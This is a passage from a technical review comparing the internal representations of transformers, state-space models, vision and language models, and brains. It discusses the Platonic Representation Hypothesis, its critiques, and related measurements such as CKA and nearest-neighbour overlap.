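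The failure came from the step sizes, which control how strongly each token enters the state. When the researchers applied the step sizes from the ten digits in the marked phonebook to the unmarked one, accuracy rose almost to the marked level. The opposite swap removed the marked phonebook's advantage. Enlarging the step sizes at those ten tokens was enough to make retrieval nearly perfect.

A linear probe showed why the model had not set the step sizes correctly without the marker. With the marker, the probe could recognise the right entry from the residual stream after one or two layers. Without it, recognition took nearly ten layers to reach its full level, and the step sizes reflected the entry only several layers after that. By then, some of the layers that should have stored the number had already processed it. A transformer doesn't have to identify the entry this early, because it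 keeps a record of every entry and can look one up when the question comes. Two models could therefore have similar residual streams while reading the phonebook and still differ in whether they can use the entry later.

Comparing the stored content directly is harder. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, built a sparse autoencoder for the updates that recurrent models write into their state. In 92.4 percent of cases for Gated DeltaNet and 88.1 percent for Mamba-2, replacing one of the model's own updates with a single learned feature disturbed the output less than deleting the update. But when Young retrained the autoencoder from different seeds on the Gated DeltaNet model, fewer than 1 percent of the features recurred. Features that change with the seed cannot yet be matched across architectures, and Young's method does not cover attention.

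### Moving activations between models

Cárdenas Piepereit tried to insert one model's activations into another, using four models, none of them a state-space model. Three were decoder transformers, and the method worked for one of the three pairs. The fourth was the encoder of FLAN-T5, a transformer in which each token can attend to both earlier and later tokens. A network trained to convert Qwen2's activations into FLAN-T5's found the right question in 5 percent of cases, the same rate as guessing.

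Even the successful insertions transferred the theme of a question more often than its answer. For example, when the activation came from a question about how many wheels a bicycle has, the receiving model wrote about how many legs animals have.

Cárdenas Piepereit also concludes that, as measured by CKA, a model's architectural family predicts its alignment better than its training source does. Scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 between decoders, and from 0.01 to 0.11 between a decoder and FLAN-T5. This is weak evidence. The four models came from four different developers, so no pair had the same source and a different family. Only one model was an encoder, and it also had a different training objective. Neighbour overlap did not separate the families clearly, ranging from 0.19 to 0.43 between decoders and from 0.10 to 0.40 between a decoder and FLAN-T5, and CKA scores had been higher for untrained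 models than for trained ones.

Bick and colleagues came closer to a test across architectures. They trained a Mamba-2 layer to imitate each layer of Llama-3.1-8B separately, then joined these layers into one model, which scored 33 percent on MMLU. Putting Llama's original layer 17 back raised the score to 50 percent without further training, and two aggregate heads accounted for the gain. This shows that a transformer layer can work between Mamba-2 layers. However, the layers were compatible because the Mamba-2 layers had been trained to reproduce Llama's activations, not because the two architectures had converged independently.

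### The results by level

Most of the similarities between transformers and state-space models are in the residual stream, which both have. Their mechanisms differ most clearly in the architecture-specific components that carry forward information from earlier tokens.

| Level | Agreement | Difference or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable information | Restricted probes and bottlenecks give similar results in Pythia and Mamba (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz) | The probes had an easy task; conversion from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 failed, though both are transformers (Cárdenas Piepereit) |
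| Global geometry | Higher CKA within single relations, possibly inflated by small samples (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz) | One direction dominates in transformers; state-space models spread their variance |
| Local neighbourhoods | High overlap at the same relative depth, reached after 4 percent of Pythia's training (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz) | No intermediate versions of Mamba to compare |
| Axes or features | Autoencoder features match almost as well as between two transformers (Wang and colleagues) | Individual neurons hardly match; simple features match best |
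| Mechanism | Both architectures link or collect items and then retrieve them (Wang and colleagues; Arora and colleagues; Bick and colleagues) | Different components do the work, less sharply in state-space models; Mamba-2 can recognise a relevant item too late to store it (Yarden and colleagues) |

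## Models trained on different kinds of data, and brains

The Pythia and Mamba models learned from the same text, so their similarities could come from that text and not from anything their training required. This explanation is weaker for similarities between networks with no training data in common, such as a vision model trained only on pictures and a language model trained only on text. Brains differ from language models even more, in their physical make-up, how they learn and what they learn from.

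### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks with different objectives and data "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, pictures and sentences are like those shadows, and a good enough model of either should recover the same structure behind them. The hypothesis predicts that networks should become more alike as they grow, are trained on more data and learn more tasks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the metaphysical part of the hypothesis, arguing that convergence could show that models share a statistical description of what generates their observations without showing that there is a single underlying reality.

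Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap and found that models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks were more like one another. However, 60 of the 78 were convolutional networks trained on a wide range of image collections, some synthetic. The weaker models may have differed from one another because their training images differed so much.

The better-known evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and checked how many of each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model matched those of its caption in a language model. For each pair of models, they reported the overlap between the best-matching layers. Language models that predicted web text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, in a roughly linear relationship. More detailed captions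 also raised the overlap.

The highest overlap was only about 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. To represent a caption, they averaged the language model's activations over all its tokens. Using the last token alone showed no strong alignment, but when they put the caption into a prompt ending "This is an image of a", the last token gave similar trends and slightly lower scores than averaging did.

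The vision models in these comparisons learned by classifying pictures, for example, or by filling in missing patches, rather than by predicting sequences. Whatever they share with language models therefore can't be due to both having trained on multi-step prediction. A closer test of that explanation would compare networks that predict how an environment changes after an action, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes this area as largely unexplored.

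### Convergence in an idealised world

Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect convergence, including the contravariance argument that hard tasks have few solutions. They also derive what the shared representation might be. In their idealised world, discrete events happen one after another, and each event produces one picture and one caption. A contrastive learner receives two observations and has to judge whether they occurred close together or come from unrelated moments. It bases this judgement on the dot product of their vectors. For the best possible learner,

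$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations form a nearby pair and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the quantity from which Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months.

Suppose that rain makes up 10 percent of events, open umbrellas another 10 percent, and the two together 3 percent of nearby pairs. The logarithm is then $\log(0.03/0.01)\approx1.1$. A learner trained only on pictures of rain and umbrellas and one trained only on the captions both learn these frequencies. Their dot products must therefore be the same apart from the constants, and these dot products determine the arrangement of the vectors up to rotation and reflection.

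This works only if each event corresponds to exactly one picture and one caption. If a red car and a blue car both have the caption "a car", the language model has one vector where the vision model has two, and no rotation can match them. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that pictures and text can't always fully convey the same information, and give the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" and the sight of a solar eclipse as examples. They suggest that the amount of information shared by the two kinds of data limits how closely the models can agree.

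The derivation also gives little support to the idea that multi-step prediction causes the convergence. The learner needs only data on which observations occur near each other, so it could learn from isolated pairs. Language models train on a different objective, although Huh and colleagues cite evidence that predictive training also captures these co-occurrences.

They illustrate the idea with maps of colours. One placed colours according to how often they occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs. Two others placed 20 colour words according to their vectors in language models. All three resembled a map based on how similar the colours look to people, though the comparison was made mostly by eye.

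*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) turns the hypothesis into a theorem for another kind of learner. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) learn by predicting the representation of one observation from that of a related one. The theorem concludes that such networks learn the same representation from pictures, text or any other data, up to a rotation. It assumes that

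- the same states of the world form related pairs in every kind of data;
- no two states look identical in any of them;
- training reaches the best solution, which is unique up to rotation.

The proof is short because, under these assumptions, all the networks minimise the same loss over the same world. It does not establish whether real photographs and text come close to meeting the assumptions, and captions plainly violate the second one.

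Changing the objective can also prevent full agreement. Shi, Han and colleagues, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, analysed two ideal learners with the same data but different standard contrastive losses. If $D$ is the squared distance between two inputs for the first learner, the second learner's squared distance is

$$g_t(D)=2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

Here $t$ is a temperature that sets how strongly similar inputs tend to occur together. With $t=0.5$, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become 0.79 and 1.73. The order stays the same, so every input keeps the same nearest neighbours, but a fourfold difference shrinks to about twofold, and CKA stays below 1 with any amount of data. Even agreement on the order took a lot of data in their simulations. The two learners put the distances among eight inputs in the same order in none of 96 trials with 268 million examples, and in 94 of 96 with 17 billion.

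Even with the same objective and kind of data, the training procedure can affect whether models develop the same internal organisation. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, which compress each input to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. With plain gradient descent, no two runs closely matched in neighbours or distances between inputs, because the second half of the network can undo any stretching by the first. With a penalty on large weights, runs matched reliably from about 4,000 examples.

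### Neighbours in a larger collection

A picture's nearest neighbour among 1,024 others may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues suspected that vision and language models sometimes agreed because the collection contained no closer match. They kept the original 1,024 pictures and captions as queries, but searched for neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. In a large collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption with a description of the same make of car.

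The overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell sharply:

| Size of collection | Nearest neighbour only | Ten nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The overlap expected by chance fell even faster. For ten neighbours among 15 million inputs, it is about 0.0000007. The measured overlap of 0.008 is still roughly 12,000 times that, so the models clearly have something in common. Koepke and colleagues reply that comparison with chance is the wrong standard for convergence, since identical representations would give identical neighbours in a collection of any size.

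Overlap fell much less in comparisons within one kind of data, staying between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. One comparison was between two sizes of OpenLLaMA, which are similar enough to favour agreement. DINOv2 and the vision half of CLIP make a fairer comparison because they had different objectives, with CLIP learning to match pictures with captions. These results show that enlarging the collection doesn't by itself eliminate the overlap.

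As the collection grew, the overlap between vision and language models stayed about the same if the researchers always counted the nearest 1 percent of inputs as neighbours (10,000 in a collection of a million). The models place a picture in the same general region but differ on which few pictures are most like it.

Gröger and colleagues found that local agreement survives calibration, while the rise in global similarity largely disappears. But their "local" neighbourhoods contain ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1 percent, so Koepke and colleagues regard them as coarse. On this reading, the local and global results describe the same broad overlap.

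### The trend with stronger language models

The hypothesis predicts that stronger language models will overlap more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested this on 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the original study. They fitted a line to the original models and checked whether it predicted the newer models' overlap with the vision model DINOv2. The newer models did better on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, but their overlap levelled off. The line's $R^2$ was between −1.75 and −0.58, so it predicted less accurately than guessing the newer models' average overlap every time. Leaving out models with further training after pretraining didn't restore the trend.

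The trend partly continued on HellaSwag and on predicting Wikipedia text, with $R^2$ values of 0.30 and 0.49. These tests are closer to next-token prediction, so agreement with vision models may depend more on how well a language model predicts text than on how well it reasons. Each comparison also kept the vision model fixed. The overlap levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but vision and language models might still converge if both improved together.

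The size of the collection mattered here too. Among a million pictures, stronger language models no longer shared noticeably more of their ten nearest neighbours with DINOv2 than weaker ones did. The trend returned when the researchers counted the nearest 1 percent instead.

Koepke and colleagues also relaxed the one-to-one pairing of pictures and captions, using collections with 11 captions for each picture or 12 pictures for each caption. Overlap fell again, but this is weak evidence about the networks. With many pictures per caption, a picture's nearest neighbours are often other pictures with the same caption, which the standard measure does not count as matches. The researchers treat this as a flaw in the measure.

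### Coarse and fine structure

To find out what the two kinds of model share, Koepke and colleagues turned to ImageNet, where every picture has a category, and had another model write a detailed caption for each one. They compared vision with language models and used agreement between two vision models as a ceiling:

| Measure | Agreement between vision and language, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|
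| CKA | 83–92% |
| Order of all distances (RSA) | 51–58% |
| Order of distances between category averages | about 84% |
| Order of distances within a category | 77–85% |

They conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. Part of the evidence is that agreement between the two kinds of model on the order of distances was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three strongest directions of each representation, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Different vision models agreed with each other on the weaker directions, as did different language models, so those directions were not noise.

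The table fits this summary less well. Relative to the ceiling, the models agreed about as well on distances within categories as on distances between them, and least well on all distances combined. The difference may therefore lie partly in how much weight details get relative to categories, for example whether two unlike dogs are further apart than a dog and a wolf.

Missing information doesn't explain the whole gap. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues compare the models to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a species perceives it. A tick senses heat and a bat uses echoes, so the worlds they perceive overlap only in part.

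### Replies and refinements

Shi and colleagues agree that the overlap falls but attribute at least part of the fall to a change of scale. In a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to the query, so the same measure tests finer distinctions. They repeated the test on sets of 256 to 16,384 pictures and measured how much overlap the models lost each time the set doubled in size:

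| Models compared | Loss of overlap per doubling |
|---|---|
| Vision and language | about 33% |
| Two vision models | about 14% |
| Two Pythia models from different seeds | less than 1% |
| Unrelated representations | 50% |

This reply only partly contradicts Koepke and colleagues. They also describe the larger collection as a finer test. Pairs of a vision model and a language model lost far more overlap on it than the other pairs did. Both studies found that overlap stays roughly stable when the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection.

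Shi and colleagues challenge Gröger's result about global similarity more directly. Chance CKA is higher in layers whose activations spread over more dimensions, and the threshold Gröger and colleagues subtract follows the highest chance level among all the layers. In one family of Llama models, calibrating the best score across layers changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families they tested. Global convergence therefore remains an open question.

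Neither trend is secure, however, because a few extreme activations can determine whether larger models appear to converge with vision models or diverge from them. The original study limited these activations before comparing models. With this step, CKA and neighbour overlap both rose with model size in the BLOOMZ family, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.84 at middle depth. When Shi and colleagues left the step out, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92.

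You and colleagues had found that models agree more on which inputs are related than on the distances between them, and they saw the same pattern between video and text in 143 pairs of models. Their global measure was the overlap between minimum spanning trees. Shi and colleagues calculated that this measure was mostly local, because about 88 percent of the links the two trees shared were between nearest neighbours. The other links also matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, so the two kinds of model share some global structure, but there was no clear evidence that this increased with model size.

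Ideal learners with different contrastive losses put distances in the same order and differ only in scale. Shi and colleagues also tested whether this holds for vision and language models, by fitting an arbitrary increasing function from one model's distances to the other's. The function explained only about 0.1 percent more of the difference than a straight line did, so distances in real vision and language models differ in order as well as scale.

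*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports closer agreement when representations are compared by their effect on the output. At a given layer, each word (or each class, in an image classifier) has a vector that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately mapped one model's vectors onto another's, including those for words left out of the fit. When a word's vector from a text-only model was rotated and added to the representation of one region of a picture in a model that handles both pictures and text, the second model reported a different object in that region.

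Most of the other evidence is correlational, so an intervention that changes the output is valuable. But the second model had learned from text, so the intervention doesn't show that a network trained only on pictures would respond the same way.

### Translating between text models without examples

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, propose a stronger version of the hypothesis, but only for networks with the same objective and the same kind of data. They claim that one can learn to translate between the representations of two such networks without knowing which vectors correspond.

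Their method, vec2vec, works on text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. It receives a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different passages, and trains a small network to convert one kind into the other. Four requirements guide the training:

- A second network, trained to tell converted vectors from real ones, should fail.
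- Converting a vector into the other space and back should return the original.
- Passing a vector through the shared space and back into its own should also return it.
- Conversion should preserve the dot products between vectors.

This can work only if the clouds of points have similar and sufficiently irregular shapes. The square formed by "cup", "cups", "cat" and "cats" would not be enough, because it looks the same after a quarter turn, so its corners could not be told apart.

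To test a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether the converted vector of a passage was closer to the second model's vector for that passage than to those of 8,191 others. The table gives the share of correct matches for some of the pairs, with the network on which each model is based:

| Translation | Questions and Wikipedia text | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| GTE (BERT) to GTR (T5) | 91% | 12% |
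| GTR (T5) to E5 (BERT) | 84% | 1% |
| Granite (RoBERTa) to Stella (BERT) | 98% | 13% |
| Stella (BERT) to GTE (BERT) | 100% | 100% |

The last row is not evidence of convergence. The two models' vectors matched perfectly even without translation, probably because both inherited much of their representation from BERT. The first three rows are much more impressive, because those pairs produced no correct matches without translation, and neither did standard matching methods that had access to the full list of candidate vectors.

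Jha and colleagues also report high cosine similarity between translated and true vectors, but this figure is less informative. It was 0.75 for translation from GTE to GTR, while a matching method that got every passage wrong still reached 0.70.

Translation was much weaker on medical records, as the table shows, although the right answer usually still ranked far better than chance. This suggests the match between the spaces is closest for the kind of text used to fit the translator. Accuracy was 92 percent with a million vectors from one of the models, 81 percent with 50,000, and 1 percent with 10,000. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts. A failed attempt does not necessarily mean that the two spaces have different shapes.

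All of these embedding models are transformers, so vec2vec's results are weak evidence about recurrent networks. Its results for CLIP, whose text vectors were trained to match pictures, depended on the source model. Translation from Granite to CLIP found the right passage 35 percent of the time, and translation from GTE almost never did. Vec2vec's success is good evidence that text-embedding models with different starting points share geometry, but their common training objective may be the reason.

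### Comparisons with brains

Brains have no residual stream or tokenizer and were not trained by gradient descent on web text, so comparing models with brains seems to provide the independence that comparisons between networks lack. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats brain activity as another view of the reality behind pictures and text. If the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is right, the factors that make models more alike should also make them more like brains.

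In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 630 models with brain scans of four people. Each person had looked at thousands of everyday photographs during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow. The researchers gave the same photographs to 594 vision models and captions of them to 36 language models, then used CKA to compare each layer with 180 brain regions.

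Models that scored higher on benchmarks resembled the brain more closely, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. The layers most similar to the brain were the later ones in vision models and the middle ones in language models.

The difference between 0.89 and 0.53 does not show that language models are more brain-like. The ICML 2026 version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* points out that the people were looking at pictures. The result for language models therefore concerns the meaning of visual scenes, not how the brain processes language. The two groups of models also had different benchmarks.

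The 36 language models are not independent of one another either, because most belong to a few families and some are fine-tuned versions of others in the sample, such as Llama-3.1-8B and its Tulu variant. The patterns of similarity were almost identical in all four people, with correlations above 0.99 for language models, but this shows only that the measurement is repeatable. Any property of the photographs that affected both the models and the brains would produce the same consistency.

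One such property could be the broad category of a scene. In the ImageNet comparisons by Koepke and colleagues, three directions accounted for 80 percent of the weight in CKA. A language model could score well in a comparison with the brain by separating people, animals and food, even if it arranged everything within those categories quite differently. Chance could also contribute, because larger models tend to have higher chance CKA and also tend to perform better. This effect should be small with nearly 25,000 photographs per person, but the differences between models may be small too.

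Huh and colleagues cite two earlier studies that offer other explanations for models' similarity to brains. Antonello and Huth suggested that the similarity depends on how general a model's representations are, not on the particular task it learned. Conwell and colleagues found that the training data played a large role. Either factor could make similarity to brains correlate with performance even if the model and the brain use different methods.

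Language models may also resemble brains partly because they learn from text that people wrote. Training on this text is a little like distillation, with human brains as the teachers. A model could learn from it which scenes people consider similar without discovering this independently. Labelled photographs carry human judgements in the same way. Models trained on such data are therefore less independent of the brain than the biological differences suggest.

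Shen and colleagues also followed models through training. In Pythia models, similarity to the brain began to rise after 1 percent of training and was roughly stable by 10 percent, when performance on two language tests had reached only about half its final level. In the 2025 version of the paper, they suggest that brain-like representations may be a "necessary stepping stone" to better performance. In the ICML version, they more cautiously call these representations an early correlate of learning. They also add Granger tests, which check whether including one quantity's past values improves a prediction of another quantity from its own past. Similarity to the brain predicted later performance more reliably than the reverse.

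Such a test cannot establish a cause, because anything a network learns early, such as which words are common, would also rise before performance does and could help predict it. The timing resembles what Kapoor and colleagues found between pairs of Pythia models, whose alignment peaked after about 3 percent of training. In both cases, most of the similarity appeared long before the models stopped improving.

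Shen and colleagues grouped the models by their pattern of similarity across the brain, and the groups divided mainly by architecture. Convolutional networks formed two clusters, one of older designs such as VGG and one of designs with residual connections, such as ResNet. Transformers fell outside both clusters, and among them the language models mostly grouped apart from the vision models. Models can therefore become more like the brain as they improve while still resembling it in different ways.
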